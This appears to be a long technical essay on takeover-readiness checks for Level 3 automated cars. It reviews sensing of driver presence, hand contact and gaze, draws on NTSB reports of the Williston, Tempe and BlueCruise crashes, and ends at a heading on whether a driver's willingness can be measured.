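The most serious contradiction is over whether the driver of a Level 3 car must pay constant attention. Gil and colleagues require it, but Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the SAE levels, said in an interview that from Level 3 upwards the person in the driver's seat is free "to do other things" (*Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'*, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, 2021). She also rejected in-between categories such as "Level 2-Plus".

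The demand for constant attention probably comes from the fatal crashes that Gil and colleagues cite, of a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. They describe both cars as driving in Level 3 mode, but both relied on a person to supervise them. Constant attention is a sensible requirement for such cars.

Requiring supervision in a Level 3 design makes the takeover check nearly redundant. Supervised autonomous driving has the same precondition as the takeover, apart from the radio, and a five-second lapse triggers the fallback plan. When the car nears the city, the driver has therefore either met those conditions within the last five seconds or already triggered the fallback plan. The design doesn't allow a driver to spend ten minutes reading in the passenger seat. Dropping the attention and hands conditions from autonomous driving would resolve the conflict with Level 3 and give the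 takeover check a purpose.

Two diagrams give different conditions for the radio. In one, the precondition is that the volume is not high. In the other, which shows the actions, the car turns the radio down whenever the volume is not low. These rules are equivalent if the radio has only two volumes. At a medium volume, however, the precondition is met but the car still turns the radio down as a preparatory action. The prototype acts only when the volume is high, while the follow-up requires low volume.

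The same mismatch would matter much more for attention than for a radio, where the worst result is that somebody misses part of a song. If one developer required attention to be high and another only required it not to be low, the second developer's car could give control to a driver who was half watching a film.

The last step of the general procedure is also a problem, because it returns the car to autonomous mode whatever the task was. If the car followed this step literally, it would give the driver control at the city boundary and then take it back where it cannot drive itself. Gil and colleagues probably meant that the car goes back to monitoring its surroundings, since in the follow-up a takeover leaves the car in manual mode.

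The car also seems to break the procedure in one of the reported tests. The driver asked for autonomous driving while her hands were off the wheel and she was not paying attention, then ignored the car's requests to correct this. The car displayed a message that it was in autonomous mode, and started the fallback plan five seconds later. Under the procedure, it should give that feedback only after the precondition holds. The message is missing from the list of expected results for this test, but Gil and colleagues report that the outcome was as expected.

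The test may only have been described wrongly, or the car may really have switched to autonomous mode with an unready driver. Even a false message could do harm, because a driver who believes the car is driving itself has less reason to look up. But refusing to switch would not clearly have been safer, because the car began in assisted driving, which leaves much of the work to the driver, and she was neither holding the wheel nor watching the road. This situation may belong under Gil and colleagues' separate emergency task, in which the car takes control from a driver who cannot continue.

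Their comparison apparently checked that each expected event happened, but didn't check for unexpected ones. Tests of a takeover need both checks, because above all they must rule out a transfer of control while part of the precondition is false.

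## How can a system sense where a person and their hands are?

A car can avoid giving control to an unready driver only if its sensors give it accurate information about the driver. Two of the conditions in Gil and colleagues' takeover check are being in the driver's seat and having hands on the wheel. With most sensors, the car has to infer both from indirect measurements, such as weight on a cushion or twist in the steering column.

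### Who is in the driver's seat?

Five kinds of sensor can help to answer this question.

| Sensor | What it measures | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat pressure sensor | Weight on the cushion | Something heavy is on the seat | Whether it is a person, who it is and which way they face |
| Belt buckle switch | Whether the buckle is closed | The belt is fastened | Who is in the seat and how they are sitting |
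| Identity tag or electronic key | A radio signal from the tag | The tag is nearby | Whether its owner has it, and often which seat it is in |
| Cabin camera | An image of the cabin | Posture, the direction of the face and perhaps identity | Anything hidden, badly lit or out of the frame |
| Cabin radar | Small movements, such as breathing | A living body is present | Who it is and whether they could drive |

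Sensor readings can all be correct and still mislead a system about who is driving. Suppose a car's owner is in the passenger seat with the key in her pocket, and her fifteen-year-old son is at the wheel. The driver's seat is occupied, the belt is fastened and a licensed driver's key is in the car, but the son has no licence. Gil and colleagues' prototype avoids this mistake with a tag reader in each front seat, and a camera that recognises faces could also avoid it.

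A driver can also be in the right seat but unable to drive from it. She may have reclined it to rest or turned round to talk to somebody in the back, and a pressure sensor could give much the same reading as if she were sitting upright. The car needs at least the seat's position and a view of her body to detect whether she can reach the pedals. *Driver-Net* (2025), a study of how to assess takeover readiness, used three cameras in a simulator built around a real Jaguar. One faced the driver's head, one looked over the shoulder at the hands, and one on the passenger's side recorded the whole body. The dashboard may still hide the feet from the side camera.

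Radar can detect a person who is sitting still, because the chest moves slightly with each breath. *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026) found that a radar falsely detected a person in an empty room in about 1% of frames with the vendor's processing, and in none with a new method. The study also found that a less sensitive setting reduces false alarms but can miss the weak reflections from people who are hardly moving. Detection is harder in a car, because the car vibrates and the person in the next seat is breathing too.

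How sensitive a presence detector should be depends on its purpose. A system that looks for a child left in a parked car must above all avoid missing anyone. Before a takeover, it is worse to report a driver who is not there than to miss one who is.

A power plant operator may only need to be on site, which a door badge can show fairly well. A remote driver has to be at a particular desk, and a logged-in computer does not show that anyone is sitting there.

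### Why steering torque misses a light hand

Many cars use torque, or turning force, to infer whether the driver is holding the wheel. Power steering already needs a torque sensor, so this costs very little extra. The sensor measures the twist in a torsion bar, a metal rod that connects the steering wheel to the mechanism below it.

Moreillon, Tamura and colleagues (2020), in *Hands On/Off Detection Based on EPS Sensors*, explain why this reading is not simply the force of the driver's hands:

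torque at the sensor = driver's torque − (wheel's inertia × wheel's angular acceleration)

When the wheel is still, the last term is zero and the sensor measures only the driver's torque. When something else shakes or turns the wheel, the sensor registers torque even if nobody is touching it. Moreillon and colleagues recorded this on a cobbled road, and on smooth asphalt while the automation swung the wheel from side to side. In both cases the disturbance was larger than the driver's torque. The second case is a problem for a takeover check, because the automation is still steering when the car has to detect where the driver's hands are.

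They estimate how much of the twist comes from the wheel's inertia, subtract it, and compare the rest with a threshold. They set the threshold above any error they expect to remain, so that a bump in the road does not count as a hand, but the torque from a real hand can also fall below it. A hand resting lightly on the rim hardly turns it, and even a heavy hand at the top creates almost no torque if it presses straight down towards the hub.

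Moreillon and colleagues count hands as on the wheel only if the grip is firm enough to steer with, so missing a light touch is not necessarily a mistake. They regard a false "hands on" as the dangerous error, because the car might then give up control to somebody who isn't holding the wheel.

A driver's torque also passes through zero whenever she changes from pulling one way to the other, so the detector waits before it reports that her hands are off. It detects hands on in about a tenth of a second, but can take almost two seconds to detect hands off. Moreillon and colleagues allow only four seconds for the whole change to manual driving, so the delay could take up nearly half of it. The detector made no errors in two short demonstrations at 20 km/h, which is too little evidence to estimate how often it would fail on a motorway.

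More recently, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of Hands-off Detection Function for Steering Wheel*, adjusted the threshold to the car's speed and the road's condition, and report that this reduced interference from the road surface. This should allow more sensitive detection on smooth roads, but bumps on a rough road could still mask a light touch.

### The Williston crash

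On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a lorry that was turning across its path near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. Autopilot, a Level 2 system, used steering torque to judge whether he was engaged.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip. In that time, it detected steering torque from the driver seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. The longest period between warnings without detected torque was nearly six minutes.

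Seven times, the car displayed a message to hold the steering wheel, and six of those times it then sounded a chime. It never sounded the second, louder chime. The system was therefore working much as Tesla had designed it, and the driver was doing enough to keep it running.

The figure of 25 seconds could be too low, since torque sensing can miss a hand. But the NTSB says the weight of a driver's hands was enough for Autopilot to detect them, so this driver probably had his hands off the wheel for most of the trip. The recorded data showed no braking or steering before the collision, although the investigators concluded that he had enough time to see the lorry and act.

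Better hand detection would not have solved the main problem, because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. The NTSB concluded that steering torque was "a poor surrogate means" of determining how engaged a driver was. Checking the driver's location would also have found nothing wrong at Williston, since he was in the driver's seat with his belt on. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to his overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods.

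Above 45 mph, the car in the crash could wait up to five minutes before it displayed the first warning. In September 2016, Tesla shortened the wait to three minutes if there was a vehicle ahead and two if there was not. After three warnings, the new software switched off automatic steering for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. These changes limited how long a driver could go without touching the wheel, but the car still detected the driver's hands by measuring torque on the wheel.

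### Capacitive wheels and cabin cameras

Carmakers have since made wide use of capacitive steering wheels, which detect touch rather than force. Hollmer and Fischer (2023), in *Hands-on detection for steering wheels with neural networks*, describe one in which a mat under the surface of the wheel forms part of an electrical circuit. The circuit oscillates at the frequency

f = 1 / (2π√(L(C₁ + C₂)))

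where L is the inductance of a coil, C₁ is the capacitance of a fixed capacitor and C₂ is the capacitance of the mat. A hand on the wheel increases C₂, so the frequency falls. The driver doesn't have to push or pull, which is why this method can detect a light hand that torque misses.

*Concepts for Steering Wheel Hands-off-detection* (Kudale and Zhou, 2026), a master's thesis written with Volvo Cars, lists gloves, moisture and temperature changes among the things that disturb capacitive sensing. The sensitivity is also hard to set, because the wheel misses a weak touch if it is too low and responds to a hand that is close but not touching if it is too high. Volvo sometimes combines the capacitive mat with steering torque, which can help when thick gloves weaken the mat's signal.

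A driver who is touching the wheel may not have a usable grip, for example if she has two fingers on the rim while the rest of her hand holds a cup. Pressure sensors on the rim can measure grip directly, but people grip with different strengths. According to *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection*, a review of such sensors, men apply significantly more force than women. A single threshold for everyone would therefore probably reject more women than men who were holding the wheel properly.

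A camera can show what the hands are doing when they are off the wheel. In *Driver-Net*, a camera over the driver's shoulder lets the system work out where each hand is and how long it has been off the wheel. The system can then distinguish a driver whose hands are in her lap from one who is holding a laptop. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, accepts hands either on the wheel or "ready to grab it" in its rating protocol for Level 2 systems, but a sensor in the wheel cannot detect whether hands are ready to grab it.

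Cameras depend on what is in view. *Deep Learning-Based Driver's Hands on/off Prediction System Using In-Vehicle Data* (Pyeon, Kim and colleagues, 2023) points out that a camera mounted above the driver's head has trouble detecting a hand underneath the wheel. Processing speed used to be another problem. Hollmer and Fischer cite an earlier camera system that took about eleven seconds per image. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) reports a system that recognises 17 kinds of driver behaviour and processes about 16 images a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, an inexpensive single-board computer.

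Production cars also began to use cameras that face the driver. The 2018 Cadillac CT6 had one on its steering column that tracked the position of the driver's head. But in IIHS's first ratings of safeguards for Level 2 systems, published in March 2024, only one of 14 systems was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were in the lowest group, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024). The ratings also cover safeguards such as alerts and emergency procedures, so they do not measure how often the sensors were wrong. They are more than two years old, and the two Tesla systems tested used software from before a December 2023 recall.

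Some drivers have deliberately deceived sensors of these kinds, so a designer cannot assume that every reading comes from a cooperative driver.

### What counts as an error?

Published accuracy figures for hand detection look high but measure different things. Pyeon and colleagues trained a neural network to detect hands from four steering-related signals. They collected about five hours and 25 minutes of data from three drivers on quiet roads, mostly at 30 to 90 km/h, and kept a fifth of it for testing. Copper tape on the wheel, connected to a capacitive sensor, recorded when the drivers were actually touching it. Hollmer and Fischer recorded 90 minutes of touches at set points on their capacitive wheel, then tested the finished system with ten touches at each point.

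| Study | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pyeon and colleagues | The right answer for each tenth of a second | 86.57% |
| Pyeon and colleagues | A change detected within one second, with the new answer held for more than a second | 92.34% |
| Hollmer and Fischer | The right answer for each fifth of a second of recorded data | 99.08% |
| Hollmer and Fischer | A grip with one or two hands detected | 100% |
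| Hollmer and Fischer | A four-finger touch on the inside of the rim detected | At most 7 out of 10 |
| Hollmer and Fischer | A two-finger touch on the inside of the rim detected | None |

The model from Pyeon and colleagues was wrong on about one sample in seven, but it failed to detect only about one change in thirteen quickly enough. The second measure is closer to what a takeover check needs, because the check has to detect when the driver takes hold of the wheel. That failure rate is still high if the car has to detect this change before every takeover.

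Hollmer and Fischer's system scored 99.08% but missed one type of touch every time. Their labelling method may be part of the reason. A program labelled the recordings by looking for jumps in capacitance, so it may have failed to label touches that caused no clear jump. The inside of the rim has a seam where the missed touches occur, which leaves the fingers further from the mat.

These percentages cannot show whether torque or capacitance is the better method, because the researchers define "hands on" differently. Both of these studies count contact as hands on, while Moreillon and colleagues require a firm grip. A wheel that registered a two-finger touch as hands on would be right by the first definition but dangerously wrong by the second.

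*Triboelectric sensor gloves for real time behavior identification* (2025) describes gloves that generate electrical signals as the hands move and touch things. It reports 94.72% accuracy, but only at telling six non-driving activities apart, and the driver has to wear the gloves.

A cabin camera could also have a good average score but often fail to detect drivers who wear headscarves. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* recommends testing these cameras across skin tones, eyewear, head coverings and lighting.

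### Missing, stale and conflicting readings

In Gil and colleagues' precondition, each condition is either true or false. A system using real sensors must also be able to record a condition as unknown and look for better evidence before it transfers control.

A system should therefore never treat a missing reading as a pass. Automotive Fleet describes how IIHS engineers test a car's response when they block the driver-facing camera's lens or obscure the driver's face. In some cases the car can measure the same thing another way. For example, if the sensor that tracks the steering motor's position fails, Huang and colleagues' system uses only the frequencies in the torque signal to detect whether hands are on the wheel.

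A broken sensor can keep sending readings that are wrong. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) gives the example of a road-facing radar that, because of electrical interference, reports the car in front as much further away than it is. A seat sensor could similarly keep reporting that a driver is in the seat after she has moved out of it. The car can catch some of these faults by checking whether a reading changes when it should, for instance when somebody gets in or out.

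Every reading also needs an expiry time, which should depend on how quickly the thing being measured can change. Leaving the driver's seat of a moving car takes several seconds, so a seat reading from one second ago is still useful. A driver can let go of the wheel in a fraction of a second, so a hand reading of the same age is much less reliable.

Smoothing can hide how old or uncertain an estimate is. Pyeon and colleagues average the model's last three estimates of the probability that the driver's hands are on the wheel. Their system reports hands on if the average is 0.6 or above and hands off if it is below 0.45. In between, it keeps its previous answer. This stops the output from flickering, but it also means that the system gives a definite answer when the reading is uncertain. Before a takeover, it would be safer to treat the middle range as unknown.

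A similar problem occurs in production lane-keeping systems, which track road markings rather than drivers. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) found that the displayed status still read "detected" in about half of the periods when the system's perception confidence was low. A takeover check that received only this status would be unable to detect the low confidence.

Now suppose a car is two minutes from the edge of a city, where it will need its driver. The seat sensor reports that the driver's seat is occupied, but the cabin camera finds nobody in it. The car could deal with this as follows:

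1. It checks that both readings are recent and that both sensors seem to be working. The camera has a clear view of the rear seats, so nothing is blocking the lens.
2. It records "in the driver's seat" as unknown and does not transfer control.
3. It looks at other evidence. The belt is fastened, and five seconds ago the camera showed the driver leaning towards the floor.
4. It asks the driver to sit up and take the wheel.
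5. If she reappears and the two sensors agree, it goes on to the other conditions. If they still disagree when the car has only just enough time left to stop safely, it starts the fallback plan.

In this case the driver has probably bent down to pick something up. Both sensors are right, because there is weight on the seat and nobody is visible in it. The readings conflict only if the car treats each as a measure of whether a driver is ready.

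For the same reason, a majority vote among the sensors would be a poor way to decide. The seat sensor and the belt switch would override the camera, but neither shows whether the driver is upright and able to reach the controls. Only the camera provides evidence of that, so its reading alone should be enough to delay the takeover.

In an emergency, the car should start its fallback plan at once and keep prompting the driver to respond, while letting her take over if she starts to steer or brake. If the sensor readings conflict at the start of the journey, the car can simply prevent the driver from switching on the automation until the readings match.

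## How can a system sense attention?

A driver can be in her seat with both hands on the wheel and still be reading a message. To detect this, a car must track where she is looking, usually with a camera that faces her. The camera can show where her eyes are pointing and whether they are open, but it is much worse at showing whether she has taken in what is in front of her.

### From an image to a gaze direction

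Vicente, Huang and colleagues (2015) describe a typical system in *Driver Gaze Tracking and Eyes Off the Road Detection System*. Its camera sits on the steering column, and the software processes each image in roughly these steps:

1. It finds the face and marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose.
2. It fits these points to a three-dimensional model of a face. This gives the head pose, meaning how far the driver has turned, nodded or tilted her head.
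3. It finds the pupils and estimates which way the eyes point within the head.
4. It combines the head and the eyes into a gaze direction, which is a line running from the eyes into the cabin.
5. It works out whether that line passes through the windscreen or somewhere else.

For a sideways glance, the fourth step is close to simple addition:

gaze angle ≈ head angle + angle of the eyes within the head

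If a driver turns her head 15° towards a screen in the middle of the dashboard and her eyes another 15°, she is looking about 30° to the side. A system that tracked only her head would miss half of that angle. How much this matters depends on the driver. In *"Owl" and "Lizard"* (2016), Fridman, Lee and colleagues analysed video of 40 drivers on real roads. Some mostly turned their heads, like owls, and others their eyes, like lizards. Measuring the eyes as well as the head helped little with the owls but a good deal with the lizards.

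NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the final report on two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system, describes how a production car judges attention from where the driver is looking. Ford divides the driver's surroundings into regions, including the windscreen, the instruments, the central screen, the side windows and the footwells. The system counts drivers as attentive only when they look at the windscreen region. It therefore presumably treats a driver who checks a side mirror as inattentive, although checking mirrors is part of driving well.

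The regions have to be large because the gaze estimate is imprecise:

error in position = distance × tan(error in angle)

Ford's monitor can be wrong by up to 4.1°. At the bottom of the windscreen, about 91 cm from the driver's eyes, that is an error of 6.6 cm. This is accurate enough to distinguish the windscreen from the footwell, but not the top of the dashboard from the road just above it. At 100 metres, the same angle covers about seven metres, or roughly two motorway lanes, so the car can detect that a driver is looking at the road ahead, but not which vehicle she is looking at.

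### Sunglasses, lighting and differences between drivers

Eyes are harder to track than heads because sunglasses, reflections from glasses, changing light and blurred images can hide the pupils. Many systems illuminate the face with near-infrared light, which lets the camera record in the dark and is invisible to the driver. This light passes through many sunglasses, but not all.

In *Driver Gaze Region Estimation without Use of Eye Movement*, Fridman, Langhans and colleagues (2016) sorted drivers' gaze into six regions using only the arrangement of their facial features. On video of 50 drivers on real roads, the system chose the right region 91.4% of the time. Vicente and colleagues built a system that does track the eyes. They tested it in a real car with different people, facial expressions and lighting, and it was more than 90% accurate at detecting eyes off the road in every condition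 they tested.

Both results are about ten years old, and current systems may well do better. But the results come from real cars, whereas a simulator has steady light and no low sun. As with hand detection, a good average can hide poor results for some drivers, such as those who wear dark glasses.

### Closed eyes and PERCLOS

Cameras can also measure how far the eyelids have dropped. The standard measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, short for percentage of eyelid closure:

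PERCLOS = time with the eyes at least 80% closed ÷ length of the period

PERCLOS is the percentage of time that a driver's eyes are mostly closed, so nine seconds in a minute gives a score of 15%. It is meant to pick up slow droops of the eyelids rather than ordinary blinks. In a laboratory study for the US Federal Highway Administration, Dinges and Grace (1998) found that it tracked lapses on a reaction-time test more closely than the other drowsiness measures they compared.

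PERCLOS is slow to respond, however, because it averages over a minute or more. A driver who shuts her eyes for four seconds in an otherwise alert minute has a PERCLOS of only about 7%, yet at motorway speed the car travels more than 100 metres in those four seconds. A monitor therefore also needs a limit on how long the eyes can stay closed at one time. Glances down also cause errors because they lower the upper eyelids, so a driver reading a phone in her lap can look as if she is falling asleep.

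### One long glance or many short ones?

Once the system has estimated where the driver is looking, it needs a limit on how much she can look away. The Ford cars in the two crashes used a single limit of five seconds and warned the driver if she looked away from the road continuously for longer than that. If she ignored the warnings, they grew more urgent, and eventually the car braked.

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, uses two limits for time spent looking away from the road. According to the NTSB, a car must detect a single glance away that lasts more than three seconds, and repeated glances away that add up to ten seconds within any 30-second period. The count restarts only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

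Suppose a driver repeatedly looks at her phone for 1.6 seconds and then at the road for 0.6 seconds. She never breaks the three-second limit, but her total time looking at the phone reaches ten seconds during the seventh glance, 13.6 seconds after she first looked down. By then she has watched the road for a total of 3.6 seconds.

Other patterns give different results.

| What the driver does | Three-second single limit | Ten-second cumulative limit |
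|---|---|---|
| Phone for 1.6 seconds, road for 0.6, repeated | No warning | Warning after 13.6 seconds |
| Phone for 4 seconds, then only the road | Warning after 3 seconds | No warning |
| Phone for 1.6 seconds, road for 2.1, repeated | No warning | No warning, because each look at the road resets the clock |

The second driver shows why a limit on cumulative glance time can't replace a limit on single glances. Neither limit catches the third driver, although she spends about 13 seconds in every 30 looking at her phone. Ford's five-second limit would not have caught any of the three.

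The reset rule matters as much as the limit. Ford's timer went back to zero whenever the monitor detected a look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds, so a brief glance or a single monitoring error could reset it. If a monitor takes five readings a second and mistakes a phone for the road in 1% of them, and the errors are independent, there is about a 22% chance of at least one error during a five-second look at the phone. Real errors tend to come in runs, so the true chance would be different, but requiring a two-second look at the road would make accidental resets much less likely.

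### What the monitor registered before the BlueCruise crashes

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, drove into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio, Texas, and the other in Philadelphia. Three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid the collisions.

In its final report, dated 31 March 2026, the NTSB gave the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as distraction, probably by the car's navigation display. For Philadelphia, it gave alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It linked the distraction in both cases to overreliance on the automation, and it also faulted Ford's driver monitoring. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance'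 contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). These positions are compatible, because the monitors seem to have worked as Ford designed them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened its own investigation and widened it to Mach-E cars from 2021 to 2024 (The Truth About Cars, *NTSB, NHTSA Investigating Ford BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*).

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver's gaze went back and forth between the central screen and the road:

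| Where he looked | Time |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

He spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen. The monitor classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning. Each glance was also shorter than two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car devices. A photograph from the monitor's camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. A single image can't show whether he was blinking, drowsy or looking down.

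The car had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time because he had looked away for at least five seconds. The NTSB calculates that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This seems to be more than the data establish, because most of the glance that led to the first warning happened before those 30 seconds began. Without that part, the recorded glances total 10 to 13 seconds, although there may have been others that were not recorded.

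That is enough to reach Euro NCAP's cumulative limit, but a warning based on it might not have come in time. The record has long gaps in which he could have watched the road for two seconds and reset the count. A three-second limit on any single glance away from the road would more clearly have helped, because it would have triggered the second warning at least two seconds sooner, ten seconds or more before the crash. The stopped car was in plain view for about 12 seconds.

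In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But the photograph from its camera shows her holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text at the time, though she could have been using an app.

Investigators tested whether the monitor could have mistaken a phone for the road by asking a man in the driver's seat of a parked Mach-E to look at a series of points. They ran the test with no phone, with a phone held upright at the top of the wheel, and with one held sideways. The monitor identified the correct region for 12 of the 15 looks and gave an inconsistent result for one. It misclassified both looks at the phone as looks through the windscreen.

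The mistake happened because the camera measures the direction of a driver's gaze but not the distance to what she is looking at, and a phone at the top of the wheel lies in nearly the same direction as the road. The camera was also on the steering column facing the driver, so it could not see the phone blocking her view. A second camera with a view of her hands might have solved this, but a more precise estimate of her gaze probably would not have. The test used one person in a parked car, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often.

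Her gaze would not have revealed her blood alcohol level either, which the NTSB estimates was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at 0.08. Ford did not design the monitor to detect impairment or drowsiness. A separate feature checked the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, but it did not work while BlueCruise was steering.

The 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, is a simpler case of looking away. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down for most of the last six seconds, then looking up about one second before the car hit a pedestrian. A system using any of the above limits on a single long look would probably have been close to warning her, but only the three-second limit would have left her much time to respond.

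### Looking, noticing and understanding

A driver looks at something when her eyes point at it, notices it when she becomes aware of it, and understands it when she works out what it means for her driving. She can look at a stopped car without noticing it, or notice it but assume it is moving. After the San Antonio crash, the driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

Understanding that a vehicle ahead has stopped can take longer than seeing it. On a dark, quiet road, the main clue is that the vehicle seems to grow as the driver gets closer. At the speed of the San Antonio car, a stopped vehicle 200 metres ahead would appear only about 3% wider after 0.2 seconds. A glance that short was enough to reset Ford's timer, but it gave the driver very little evidence that the vehicle had stopped.

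What people notice also depends on what they expect. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, Wolfe and colleagues (2019) showed people brief clips of road scenes, half with a hazard. Younger people needed about a quarter of a second to be right 80% of the time, and older people needed almost half a second. But when Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022) put a hazard in only 1% of scenes, people missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. Real motorway driving is much more like the second experiment, and a person who trusts the automation may expect hazards even less.

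Drivers who look away for longer can also respond more slowly and crash more often when they look back. In a driving simulator, Horrey and Wickens (2007) made a hazard appear just as drivers looked up from a display inside the car, leaving about 2.5 seconds before a collision. Drivers who had looked down for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average to respond, and none crashed. Those who had looked down for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds and crashed more often. These drivers were driving manually, so someone taking over after a long period of automated driving might well do worse.

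A driver can look at the road for a long time without noticing much. In a simulator study by Strayer, Drews and Johnston (2003), people who talked on a hands-free phone while driving later recognised fewer of the roadside billboards than people who had not been talking, even when they had looked straight at them. In other experiments, drivers have crashed into obstacles they were looking at.

A cognitively distracted driver is thinking about something other than driving, regardless of where she is looking. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues in WTOP News' *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (2026) that people who can take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving too.

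Cognitive distraction has some effect on where people look. Recarte and Nunes (2000) gave drivers mental tasks on real roads. The drivers' gaze covered a smaller area, and they checked the mirrors and speedometer less during tasks that involved picturing things. But a monitor that counts time spent looking at the road would score these drivers as more attentive than usual. A system could instead look for an unusually fixed gaze, but drivers may also stare straight ahead when following a car closely or driving in fog.

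### What pupils, heartbeats and brain signals add

Signals from the body can reveal mental effort when the eyes stay on the road. In the experiment by Recarte and Nunes, the drivers' pupils widened during the mental tasks. But pupils respond much more strongly to light, so driving under a bridge could widen a driver's pupils more than a difficult phone call would.

Mehler, Reimer and Coughlin (2012) tested 108 people in three age groups on real roads, using a memory task with several levels of difficulty. Heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, both increased as the task got harder. However, resting heart rates differ between people, and caffeine or an argument can also raise a person's heart rate. A car would need to learn what is normal for each driver before it could interpret a change.

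Brain signals come closest to showing whether a driver has noticed something. About a third of a second after a person registers an important event, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a response called the P300. Strayer and Drews (2007) measured it in a simulator when the brake lights of the car in front came on, and found that it was about half as large when the driver was talking on a phone. But researchers normally average the P300 over many events, because other brain activity obscures the response to any single one. It can therefore show that phone calls make people notice less in general, but it is a poor way to tell whether a particular driver has just noticed a particular lorry. It also requires electrodes, which few drivers would wear for everyday trips.

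All three signals are also limited because they measure how hard the driver is thinking, but not what the driver is thinking about. A driver working out a complicated junction could produce much the same readings as one thinking about a tax return.

### What a takeover check should ask for

BlueCruise's monitor detects lapses in attention, which suits a Level 2 system but not a Level 3 system, where the driver may have been reading for 20 minutes. A Level 3 takeover check needs to measure how long the driver has watched the road since being prompted to, whether attention counts as part of willingness or as a separate condition.

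A fifth of a second is too short. The San Antonio driver's pattern of glances would have failed a requirement of two unbroken seconds, which is Euro NCAP's reset time. But Euro NCAP applies that time to drivers who are already meant to be following the traffic. Someone who has just put down a book has more to catch up on, such as which lane she is in and what is behind her, so the check should probably require more time, and it should count looks at the mirrors as attention.

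The system could also ask the driver to do something that depends on what is outside, such as choosing the correct lane for the next exit. A correct response would be some evidence that she had understood the road ahead, which her gaze alone cannot provide. The task would take several seconds, so it suits only planned takeovers.

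## Can willingness and capability be measured?

A readiness check has to infer a driver's willingness and capability from signs that can have other causes. Engineers can look to see whether a sensor is right that she is in her seat or has a hand on the wheel. They cannot check her willingness that way, because the only evidence of what she wants is what she says and does. Her capability shows in how well she drives, but the car would have to give her control before anyone could observe that.

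### Why a driver might not respond

Suppose a car signals its driver to take over while she is playing a game on a tablet, and five seconds later she has not moved. She may be too absorbed in the game to have taken in the request. If she has taken it in, she may intend to respond after her turn, trust the car to handle the situation without her, or have decided not to drive.

These cases look alike for the first few seconds, but only the absorbed driver needs a stronger alert. A driver who is about to respond needs time, and one who trusts the car too much needs to hear that the car is about to stop driving. If the driver has refused to take over, the car should start its fallback plan.

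| Sign | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| She presses a button to confirm | She accepts control | She wants the alarm to stop |
| She is slow to put down her phone | She is absorbed or reluctant | She is ending a call, or has nowhere to put the phone |
| Her heart rate rises | She has noticed the request and feels under pressure | She has just woken up, or is having an argument |
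| She ignored an earlier request | She tends to refuse | She was asleep, or the alert was too quiet |

How strongly a delay suggests reluctance to take over depends on what the driver is doing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, distinguish self-paced tasks, such as texting, from externally paced ones, such as an incoming call. A driver can stop texting at any point, but a caller may keep talking, so the same four-second delay is weaker evidence of reluctance during a call. Looking at the warning and then going back to the phone would be better evidence, since the driver has probably noticed the warning.

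A driver's past failure to respond is also hard to interpret unless the car recorded her state at the time. If she slept through one request, that is weak evidence about whether she will be willing to take over tomorrow. Several failures to respond while she was looking at the warning would be much stronger evidence.

Some models are designed to predict the response directly. Mostafavi and colleagues cite one called DeepTake, which reached 96% accuracy at predicting whether drivers intended to take over. They also cite later research in which such models often failed with new drivers or situations. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most people in an experiment do as the experimenter asks. If 96% of participants responded, a model that always predicted a response would be 96% accurate but miss every refusal.

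### Does pressing a button prove that a driver is willing?

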